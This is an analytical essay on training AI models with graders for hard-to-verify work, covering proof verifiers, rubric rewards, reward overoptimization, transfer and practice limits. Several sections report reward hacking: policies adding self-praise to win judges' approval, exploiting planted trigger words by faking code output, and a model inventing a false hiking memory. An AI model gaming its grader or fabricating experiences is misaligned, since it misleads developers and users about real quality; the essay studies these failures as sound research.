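Researchers at OpenAI claim to have made progress on a task that is hard to grade. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students write full proofs. In a thread reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei, a member of the team (not the Jason Wei of verifier's law), described such proofs as hard to verify and wrote, "Progress here calls for going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable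 rewards." Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes him as saying that the result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Three former IMO winners graded the proofs independently and gave them 35 of 42 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*.

OpenAI's method may work on proofs because it works on many kinds of hard-to-verify tasks, or because mathematicians can usually agree whether a proof is valid. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, the team called mathematics "fairly objective", expected more disagreement over poetry, and hoped the methods would carry over to other fields.

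### The record so far

Papers from the second half of 2025 show more clearly how this kind of training works. They include the studies of proofs and research plans by Shao, Goel and their colleagues. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers instruction following, and *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) covers writing and conversation.

| Work | Grader in training | Who judged the result | Result |
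|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | A model trained on experts' scores | Human experts, on contest problems | 5 of 6 IMO 2025 problems solved |
| Instruction following | A model trained on experts' verdicts | Another model, using experts' rubrics | 51.4 before training, 58.1 after |
| Writing and conversation | Models and programs, with over 10,000 rubrics | Benchmarks, scored by models or programs | 65.3 before, 70.5 after |
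| Research plans | A copy of the untrained policy, with rubrics | Human experts, for machine learning only | Experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time |

### Training the judge first

A proof has no final answer to look up, and a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. Shao and colleagues, who work at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, therefore trained a judge for proofs, which they call a verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier earned more the closer its score s′ came to the expert's score s:

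reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

Under this formula, a verifier could earn full marks by giving the right score, even if it invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports to check whether the faults were real. The second grader's marks for report quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

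The policy then trained against the verifier. It had to write a proof and also assess it, and its reward was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The accuracy term uses the verifier's score in place of the expert's, multiplied by a mark for how sound the self-assessment is. A policy that writes a worthless proof can earn 0.24 by admitting that the proof is worthless, but earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect. This encourages the policy to look for its own mistakes and fix them before it finishes.

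As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times, and used further checks to throw out reported faults that weren't real. If enough of the remaining reports agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score, and if no real fault turned up, it got a 1. In unclear cases they discarded the proof or sent it to an expert. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels matched experts' judgments well.

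This strongly supports the idea that judges and policies can improve together, at least in mathematics. Human experts confirmed that the final system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. But the system also used a lot of computing power during the test. It started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, so the experts' marks reflect both training and search. The experts also didn't compare the system with the model before training, so the size of the gain from training is unclear. The verifier graded the proofs for another 91 problems, but its grades are weak evidence because the policy was trained to satisfy it.

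He and colleagues, at Meta, also trained their judge on experts' verdicts. Annotators marked whether each response met each criterion. Since a program can compare a judge's verdicts with the annotators', training a judge is a verifiable task even when the work it judges is not. Training raised the judge's agreement with annotators from 0.515 to 0.728, on a measure where 1 is perfect. This is a more concrete reason to expect better judges than the general progress of models, though experts still have to supply the verdicts.

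In one example from He and colleagues, a user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, sorted by duration, with each trail's name in bold, italics and underlining. The response puts the names only in bold but meets the other six of the seven criteria. A reward based on the share of criteria met would be 6/7, or 0.86. He and colleagues rewarded a response only if it met every criterion, so this one received no reward.

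With this all-or-nothing reward, the share of responses that met every criterion on their benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. With a reward for the share of criteria met, it reached 53.6%. The benchmark favors the all-or-nothing reward because it also counts only perfect responses. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not the judge used in training, graded the responses. On IFEval, where a program checks the answers, the score barely moved (89.9 to 90.0), although it had little room to rise. Human experts wrote the benchmark's rubrics, but they did not compare responses from before and after training.

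Early in training, the policy also learned to add remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers. He and colleagues stopped this with a better judge and a criterion against self-praise.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a separate, much smaller experiment on 402 prompts from the same benchmark, with a fifth of them held back for testing. The average rubric score on the held-back prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The responses also became a third shorter, so the model wasn't gaining points by writing more. Style and format improved most, while some criteria about facts and content remained unmet. The experimenters also used the held-back prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

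### Writing and conversation

Huang and colleagues, at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks that are much harder to check exactly. They used about 5,000 examples and more than 10,000 rubrics from people and models. Some rubrics covered hard constraints that a program could check. For others, a judge rated how well a response connected with the user emotionally, or how original its insights were.

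The trained model, Rubicon-preview, gained an average of 5.2 points over seven benchmarks. Much of this came from a 13-point gain on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing. The average gain on the other six was 3.9. The model gained 4.1 and 4.5 points on two creative writing tests and lost 1.9 on IFEval.

Huang and colleagues also collected human feedback, but they published no scores from it and noted that the benchmarks did not consistently reflect it. Their showcase example is a reason for caution. They asked the model when in its life it had felt most alive, using a rubric for a plain, restrained style without anything artificial. The untrained model replied that it had no such experiences and offered to help the user think about the question. The trained model invented a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, describing its body as "a symphony of ache" and the mountain as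 a companion. This reads more like a story, but it is hardly plain or restrained, and the memory is false.

Training on one kind of writing could also make a model worse at another. When Huang and colleagues trained only on creative and empathetic tasks, scores fell by about six points on two tests of following constraints. Training only on instruction-following tasks lowered scores on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. The team reduced the conflict by training on instruction following first and creative work afterwards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found a similar trade-off in an outside comparison, where Rubicon-preview beat its base model on several open-ended tests but did worse on two tests of instruction following. If such conflicts persist, adding new fields may somewhat lower performance in old ones.

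### Research plans

The study of research plans is the only one of the four in which experts compared work from before and after training. Goel and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, wanted to train a model to plan how to answer a research question. Testing each plan by carrying it out would have been far too slow, so they used published papers. One model read a paper and wrote several versions of the question its researchers had faced, a rubric for a good plan and a reference solution, and another model picked the best version. This gave 6,872 training questions in machine learning, each with ten rubric criteria.

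The grader was a copy of the policy from before training, so its only advantage was that it had the rubric, the reference solution and seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. In tests on a smaller policy, with another model doing the scoring, the rubrics made more difference than the grader's size. Removing the rubrics lowered the score from 29.7 to 20.9, while replacing a 4-billion-parameter grader with a 30-billion one raised the score only from 21.7 to 23.3, and that run was also longer.

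Goel and colleagues then recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare plans for 100 new questions. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and in 31 of the 33 comparisons where all three agreed. They found the trained model's plans more thorough and more likely to produce good results, but preferred them only 44% of the time for clarity and 36% for feasibility. Of the four studies, this one comes closest to showing a trainable task in the sense used here, though the training improved the plans, not the research itself.

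In medicine and other sciences, relative gains were 12–22%, as judged by a jury of three leading models. A policy trained only on medical questions also improved by 15% on machine learning questions. This is some evidence for the transfer Amodei described, although both tasks are research planning and the judges were models.

The experts' verdict also depended on when training stopped. The grader's scores rose throughout, but after about 120 steps, scores from a stronger model stopped rising, and the plans were filling up with unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. They point out that a lab training the most capable model would have no stronger model to check against and would need human experts.

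### The premise its holders doubt most

Goel and colleagues' warning is about improving judges, but people who expect trainable tasks to keep widening mostly express doubts about whether judging is easier than doing in the first place. Jason Wei's essay lists exceptions, such as proposing a novel diet. Amodei reserved his uncertainty for tasks that are hard to verify, and the OpenAI team expected readers to disagree about poetry.

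Amodei's three examples are hard to grade for different reasons. Good readers disagree about the quality of a novel. People might well agree on whether a mission to Mars or a discovery like CRISPR had succeeded, but only after years of work. Until then, a judge can only grade the plan, as Goel and colleagues did.

Their method also needed finished research, because the rubrics came from papers on problems that researchers had already solved. This may be enough to train a model on work that resembles past work, but for a first crewed mission to Mars, there is no completed example from which to write a rubric.

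## The case that widening stalls when graders stop tracking quality

In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the grader's scores kept rising after a stronger model's scores had levelled off. People who expect a stall think that training against a judge eventually reaches such a point in any field, and that in much open-ended work it comes too early for the training to be worth much. Their argument runs as follows:

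1. A judge's score is the quality of the work plus a systematic error.
2. Training raises whichever of the two is easier to raise.
3. As the policy improves, it drops the faults that the judge detects, so the remaining faults are mostly ones that the judge misses.
4. Beyond some point, then, more training raises the score and not the work.

### Bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

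score = r + B + ε

Here r is the true reward, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. If a judge gives a diligence memo extra credit for praising its own thoroughness, that credit is part of B. If the judge scores the same memo 0.71 and then 0.76, the difference is noise. Wang and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of B while the average of r stays level or falls.

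Bias in a grader does more damage than noise because a policy can learn to exploit it. Noise mostly cancels out over many updates, but a grader that rewards self-praise pushes every update in the same direction.

For a grader that only passes or fails an attempt, the effect of random errors is easy to work out. Suppose it passes a wrong answer with probability p and fails a correct one with probability q. Correct answers then average 1 − q and wrong ones average p, so the gap between them is

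J = 1 − p − q

With no errors the gap is 1, and with p and q both at 0.2 it is 0.6. Training still favours correct answers, but more weakly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, reports an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when it trained on clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

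Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested grader errors that a policy can learn. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, deliberately adding errors to a perfect checker. Random errors slowed training but hardly changed final performance. A rule that failed correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the policy learned to use another format.

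A checker that passed every answer containing a chosen word did much more harm. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it, mostly kept doing the arithmetic, and levelled off below its normal accuracy. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write something like code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report that it ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, against 85.6% with the clean checker. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, and training could collapse even when the checker at first passed very few wrong answers.

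### Choosing the best of 16 attempts

The simplest way to optimize against a judge's score is to generate many attempts and keep the highest-scoring one. Suppose a model writes 16 memos, and that memo quality and the judge's error are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. Quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, so their sum, the score, has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the chosen memo scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality accounts for half the variance in the scores, so on average it accounts for half of the winner's score, or 1.25. The other half is error. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the scores have a standard deviation of √5 and quality accounts for a fifth of the variance. The table also gives the result for the best of 1,000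 memos.

| Standard deviation of the error | Score, best of 16 | Quality, best of 16 | Score, best of 1,000 | Quality, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

The worst judge gives the highest scores and picks the worst memos, so a developer who looked only at scores would prefer it. Even with this judge, choosing from 1,000 memos gives a better memo than choosing from 16. Quality makes up the same share of the winning score however many memos the judge chooses from, so quality rises whenever the score does. This kind of error makes training less efficient but can't stall it.

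### When more pressure makes the work worse

Quality falls only if the error behaves differently. The error may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose one memo in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge add 10 points, and everything else is as in the middle row of the table. Few groups of 16 include such a memo, so the winner's average quality hardly changes, at 1.23. A group of 1,000 includes at least one about 63% of the time, and one of them then wins whether it is good or bad. The winner's average quality drops from 2.29 to about 1.0, which is lower than for the best of 16.

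If the judge gives a fixed bonus for a phrase, the damage eventually shrinks as the search grows. Among 100,000 memos, about 100 would contain the phrase, and the judge would choose the best of those. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, a larger search keeps finding larger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while hardly changing from the original model and doing no better work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

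But they also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty for moving away from the original model. The two reward models they examined seemed to be light-tailed. They warn, however, that the error probably isn't independent of quality in practice, since a judge's errors tend to depend on the same features as quality does.

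A reward with an upper limit also prevents the catastrophic case, and a rubric score can't exceed 1. But training still collapsed in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, where every reward was 0 or 1. For work graded by rubrics, grader errors that the policy can learn to exploit are therefore the more serious threat. Each time a memo with the favoured phrase is rewarded, reinforcement learning makes the phrase more common in later memos. If the judge passes everything that contains it, soon every memo passes, every advantage is zero and the policy stops learning. If the phrase also gets in the way of the work, as "python" did, the work gets worse.

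### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the best-known measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Using human raters to track quality throughout training would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them. It labelled the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and scored the policy's answers with the large one as a reference.

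They measured how far a policy had moved with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and wrote d for its square root. With the starting policy's reference score set to zero, the score followed one formula when they chose the best of n attempts and another when they used reinforcement learning:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

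The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down later. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β and returns to its starting level when d = α/β. If β halves while α stays the same, the peak is twice as high and twice as far away. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a better grader postponed the decline and allowed a larger gain. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

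They attribute much of the decline to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and continues to do so after extra length stops helping. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference score.

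These results come from small 2022 models, and another model supplied the reference score, so they don't show where the peak would fall for memos graded by a current judge. Gao and colleagues also expected that a policy able to actively manipulate its grader might break the pattern.

### Faults that the judge misses

In the experiments described so far, a fixed grader became less reliable because the policy learned to exploit it. A grader can also seem to get worse because the policy gets better. Suppose a set of memos contains 100 faults, of which the grader detects 70. Training removes 60 of those and none of the others. The grader detects only 10 of the 40 that remain, so its detection rate has dropped from 70% to 25% although the grader hasn't changed.

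Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. This supports the third premise, though the experiment compared different models rather than one model at different stages of training. A falling detection rate doesn't prove a stall. In the memo example the rate falls, yet the memos have 60 fewer faults than before. The stall comes later, when few faults that the judge can detect remain.

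### Who makes the argument

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), most of them at Scale AI, write that a policy trained against a rubric for long enough "learns to exploit the difference" between the rubric and quality. They attribute this to the rubric never changing. If a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized" on one prompt, it does so on every prompt, and training rewards it each time. In their runs, the reference score peaked and then fell while the training score kept climbing. *MetaRubric* reports a similar divergence and traces part of it to judges that give credit for things an answer doesn't contain.

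*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) adds that an answer can meet every criterion and still fail at the task, so even a judge that applied the criteria perfectly could pass a bad answer.

These papers describe a mechanism but don't forecast in how many fields it will block training by 2028. Yang and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. Karpathy comes closer to a forecast with his view that creative and strategic work lags because it is hard to reward automatically. The prediction of a general stall is therefore mostly extrapolated from these experiments, and it depends on whether judges can keep up with the models they grade.

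### Replies from the widening side

Those who expect the range to keep widening answer the first premise by arguing that developers can reduce the error before training starts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* argues that splitting quality into criteria makes it possible to grade work that has no exact check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, for training a model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. The researchers used a rubric only once it ranked rewrites in the order that experts preferred and its scores tracked people's ratings of the search results. During training, the training score and the scores of outside judges from other model families rose together. Unlike a memo, though, a search query is short, and its results soon show whether it was any good.

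The second premise assumes that the policy finds the error. Wang and colleagues planted a bias in each of eight training runs, and in two of them the policy never exploited it. Gupta and Joshi report that the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiments also ignored a trigger word that worked only half the time. So some biases are harmless within a training run of ordinary length. But Wang and colleagues' policy had only 4 billion parameters, and they suggest it might have found the other two biases with more training.

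Against the third premise, the widening side can say that developers don't have to keep the same judge. DeepSeek's verifier for proofs worked because the team continued to improve its labels as the policy got better. Gao and colleagues estimated the value of this. If a developer trains a new reward model k times over a run, at evenly spaced points, the final reference score rises by

βd log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same each time, which they did not test. They also trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the larger one exploited it no more than the smaller. That is mildly reassuring about stronger policies, although the comparison covered only two sizes.

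The conclusion leaves room for large gains before the peak, and a developer with a trustworthy reference score can stop there, as Goel and colleagues did. *QUBRIC* (2026), which designs the training questions and rubrics together, reports a gain of 5.5 points on Arena-Hard and an average of 6.3 points on three reasoning tests that it did not train on. To reduce the decline after the peak, Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single shortcut always raises the score. In their runs this made the decline smaller but barely changed the peak, so it would do little for a developer who already stops at the right moment.

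### A wall, a slowdown, or a stall in some fields

Experiments don't support the strongest version of the stall view, which is that some work has a permanent limit on quality that no amount of better judging or expert effort can raise. In Gao and colleagues' results, larger reward models and more labels both led to better work. The best case for a permanent limit is in work where the experts' own labels are unreliable, and novels are an obvious candidate. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any gap between what people mark as better and what they really want. More labels of the same kind wouldn't close that gap.

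A weaker version is that progress continues but becomes a *slowdown paid for in expert labour*. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the achievable gain in quality depends on the number of labelled comparisons, M, and on how far the policy may move, K, measured as KL divergence:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

If labels are scarce, log M is the smaller of the two, and moving the policy further adds nothing. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of many answers. The formula fitted the results well. It has no upper limit, which counts against a permanent stall, but it grows very slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40%, and raising it by another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons.

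The labels in that experiment came from a model and cost little. If experts made 300,000 comparisons and spent on each the 45 minutes that Goel and colleagues allowed, the work would take 225,000 hours, or more than 110 years for one person working full time. A laboratory might pay for that in a field as valuable as programming, but probably not in most others. The estimate may well be too high, because the formula covers only judges that learn solely from comparisons. A judge built from a strong general model has already learned a good deal about memos before it is trained on any labels, and an expert who writes a reference answer gives it much more information than one who only picks a winner.

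The weakest and most plausible version of this case is that widening stalls only in some fields. Fields differ in how much a reliable label costs, how far experts agree, and how easily a policy can find the judge's mistakes. Mathematicians seldom disagree about a proof. Labelling a diligence memo takes more expensive experts and confidential files, and it is hard to say what a correct label for a novel would be.

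By the end of 2028, it may be hard to tell whether the widening has only slowed or has hit a limit. If a laboratory decides that labels for legal work cost too much and stops after one attempt, lawyers will see no improvement, just as they would if training on legal work were impossible.

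## The view that something other than graders sets the limit

On both the widening view and the stall view, AI can be trained on a field's tasks once developers have a reliable grader for them. The two views differ on how many such graders developers will get. Two other groups doubt that graders set the limit. On the *transfer view*, training on verifiable tasks also improves a model's open-ended work, so that work doesn't need its own grader. On the *practice view*, even an excellent grader isn't enough, because models need a huge number of attempts to learn anything and much of the world's work doesn't allow that many.

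### Toner's two questions

In April 2025 Helen Toner, who works at a policy research center at Georgetown University, asked two questions in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Where besides mathematics and coding can developers automatically grade answers to hard problems? And how far will gains in the graded areas carry over to other tasks? She argued that rapid progress would continue only if at least one of the answers was favorable to developers.

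Toner guessed that developers would find ways to grade some further fields automatically, but only a small proportion of what people want AI to do. She expected training in those fields to generalize well enough that a small, hand-picked set of examples, perhaps hundreds or thousands, would produce excellent results in many others. She didn't know whether one such set could cover something as broad as "be a personal assistant" or whether developers would need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

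Developers have already trained models against graders for proofs, research plans, medical answers and creative writing, although few of these projects asked experts to compare work from before and after training. Laboratories are also buying more reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) that, according to a Scale AI product head, it made up more than half of the company's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. The product head also said that some generalization happens but has "fundamental limitations". Scale AI sells training tasks, so it would benefit if laboratories needed a separate set of tasks for every skill.

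The second question is about transfer, and researchers have since measured it.

### Training on mathematics and testing on other work

The most encouraging early result came from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, in which Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems alone, rewarding only correct answers. Its score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 on a coding test and from 42.6 to 57.7 on GPQA-Diamond, the science test. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, its average rose from 45.7 to 53.2. When they trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems, that average fell to 29.0 or lower. So how well the training carried over to other tasks depended on the method as well as the subject.

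Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less. They compared 18 openly available models with the same models before reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics tests and 5.8 on coding tests, but lost 0.3 on tests of law, finance, medicine and similar knowledge. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics problems, and it also got worse at the knowledge tests.

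This is limited evidence. In the same experiment, a model trained directly on 40,000 knowledge questions also got worse at the knowledge tests, so the method may have failed to teach such a small model this material. The results also varied widely across the 18 models, with changes on tests outside a model's training field ranging from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

Both studies used tests with answers that a program can check, so neither shows whether open-ended work improves. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Where and What to Reward?*. They started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with no training in conversation and trained each copy on 5,000 prompts, changing only the kind of prompt and the grader. The last two columns of the table show how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a fixed opponent.

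| Training prompts | Grader | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields | Model with a reference answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

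Training on mathematics with an answer key improved scores on two chat benchmarks, producing 45% of the gain that came from training on chat itself on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. More training on verifiable questions didn't close the gap. A comparison model trained on 46 times as many questions scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two benchmarks, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar gap on AlpacaEval, scoring 35.6 after training on verifiable questions and 63.6 after training on chat.

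These gains probably overstate what a commercial model would get from the same training. The starting model had never learned to hold a conversation, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to give a usable answer. The scores also came from a judge rather than experts. When Yin and colleagues used a second judge, the gap on AlpacaEval was smaller (21.9 for chat training against 8.9 for mathematics), but the order stayed the same. They tested only single answers, so we can't tell from this experiment how far training on code would improve a diligence memo that takes hours of work.

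*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, 2025) also reports that reasoning learned from verifiable tasks doesn't carry over well to open-ended ones such as outlining an essay or planning meals. Training on about 7,000 varied prompts with a reward model worked better. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way outperformed the standard version, whose developers used more than 25 million examples. This fits Toner's guess that a few thousand examples might be enough, but each example still needed a grader.

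In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training also transferred from chat to mathematics and coding. The chat-trained model saw no reference answers, yet nearly matched the mathematics-trained one on both. A grader for open-ended work can therefore be useful well beyond that work, which lends some support to the view that the range of trainable tasks will keep widening.

### How much a model learns from each attempt

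The practice view starts from the inefficiency of learning by trial and error. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated this inefficiency in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compared reinforcement learning with *pre-training*, the earlier stage in which a model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text.

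One bit of information is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In pre-training, each token gives the model at most about 16 bits. Late in training it gives about 3, because the model can already predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded, and that result gives it at most one bit. Ord thought a million tokens was a reasonable guess for tasks that take a person an hour or more. He concluded that an hour of reinforcement learning offers a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pre-training.

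Even one bit is the best case. If a model passes with probability p, the verdict on one attempt carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when p is 50%, but only 0.14 when p is 2%, which is about the lowest pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept.

A better grader would help only a little. The diligence memo's rubric had four yes-or-no criteria, so its marks carry at most 4 bits. That is four times as much as a single verdict, but the shortfall Ord describes is at least a thousandfold. He thinks reinforcement learning will therefore make models very strong in the areas where they train but add little breadth, and that new models will surprise their developers with unplanned abilities less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did.

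Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He adds that some bits are more valuable than others, since knowing whether a task succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

The experiment by Yin and colleagues shows how much this second caveat can matter. Their model made 61,440 attempts at mathematics problems, and the answer key marked each one right or wrong. Those marks come to less than 8 kilobytes of information, yet the model's coding score rose by 24 points. So little information could hardly have taught it to program, and the training more likely brought out abilities it already had from pre-training.

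If that is right, transfer should be strongest in fields that pre-training covered well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models trained on other subjects improved at mathematics, code and science, but improved little at logic puzzles, simulations and work with tables, which are rarer in pre-training text. Models also improved less on harder mathematics and coding tests than on easier ones. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on games still did poorly at games but improved by 21.8% on algebra, which is hard to explain unless the training brought out something it could already do. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that gains in other subjects varied sharply with the training subject.

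This explanation counts against the transfer view in the long run, because models' unused ability must run out at some point. None of these experiments shows how close the strongest models are to that point.

### Work that a model cannot rehearse

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI had progressed more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether the right item was ordered or the taxes were filed. He answered that a task has to be verifiable and also "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it at once from the same starting point. This combines two of Karpathy's conditions, that a task should be resettable and efficient. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the same software for a coding task, but the agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout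 page, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

Computer use is an imperfect test of this argument. Patel mentions two other causes of slow progress. Models see less good image and video data in pre-training, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Grading may be another cause, given how often expert reviewers disagreed with the checking programs in the SCALECUA experiment. Patel also expects the problem to shrink as AI systems learn to build convincing copies of common applications.

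His argument is stronger for work that nobody can copy, such as building a company, winning court cases or helping a candidate win an election. The result may be clear, but it arrives after months or years, and nobody can run the same election a thousand times to find out which decision won it.

A sufficiently good judge could remove part of this obstacle, so it is partly a grading problem. Goel and colleagues improved research plans without carrying them out, because their grader could compare the written plans. Similarly, a judge that could predict which legal arguments would succeed would let a model practise without a courtroom. A judge would help less with work such as negotiation, where the model also needs an opponent who reacts realistically.

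Patel wants models to learn on the job instead. He favours a method called *on-policy self-distillation*, in which a model works on a project for, say, a week and gathers a lot of information. Developers then train the original model, which lacks that information, to make the same predictions as the experienced one. This method doesn't need a score for each step, and it teaches the model more per session than a single pass-or-fail grade would.

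But Patel suggests that the user should decide whether a week's work is worth learning from by giving it a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which is itself a grade. A busy manager who misses a wrong figure in a memo would approve the work, and the model would learn from it. Learning on the job would let models use more of the information in each attempt, but it would still depend on the grade being right.

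In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also argued that the labs' spending showed how weakly their models generalize. He reasoned that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, labs would have no reason to pay for practice tasks that teach them to use Excel. When Patel raised this in their interview, Amodei replied that Anthropic trains on many tasks to make its models generalize, not to teach them every skill. Both explanations fit the spending, so it is weak evidence for either.

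Toner has since described another limit that better grading wouldn't remove. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she described a colleague who manages research funds at Georgetown. The work involves using several awkward computer systems, following guidance documents that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. A model could practise on a thousand simulated universities and still not know these things about Georgetown.

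### What the views predict

The widening and stall views make the same predictions about what happens if graders improve and if they don't. They disagree about which will happen. The transfer and practice views make different predictions:

| | If graders improve | If graders do not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Widening and stall views | Open-ended fields keep becoming trainable | Training stops spreading beyond verifiable tasks and their near neighbours |
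| Transfer view | Open-ended work improves, with or without its own grader | Open-ended work improves almost as much |
| Practice view | Gains spread to open-ended work that models can rehearse, but not to the rest | Gains stay within verifiable work that models can rehearse |

If the transfer view is right, a forecast based on the number of trainable tasks could miss most of the progress, because it leaves out work that improves only through transfer.

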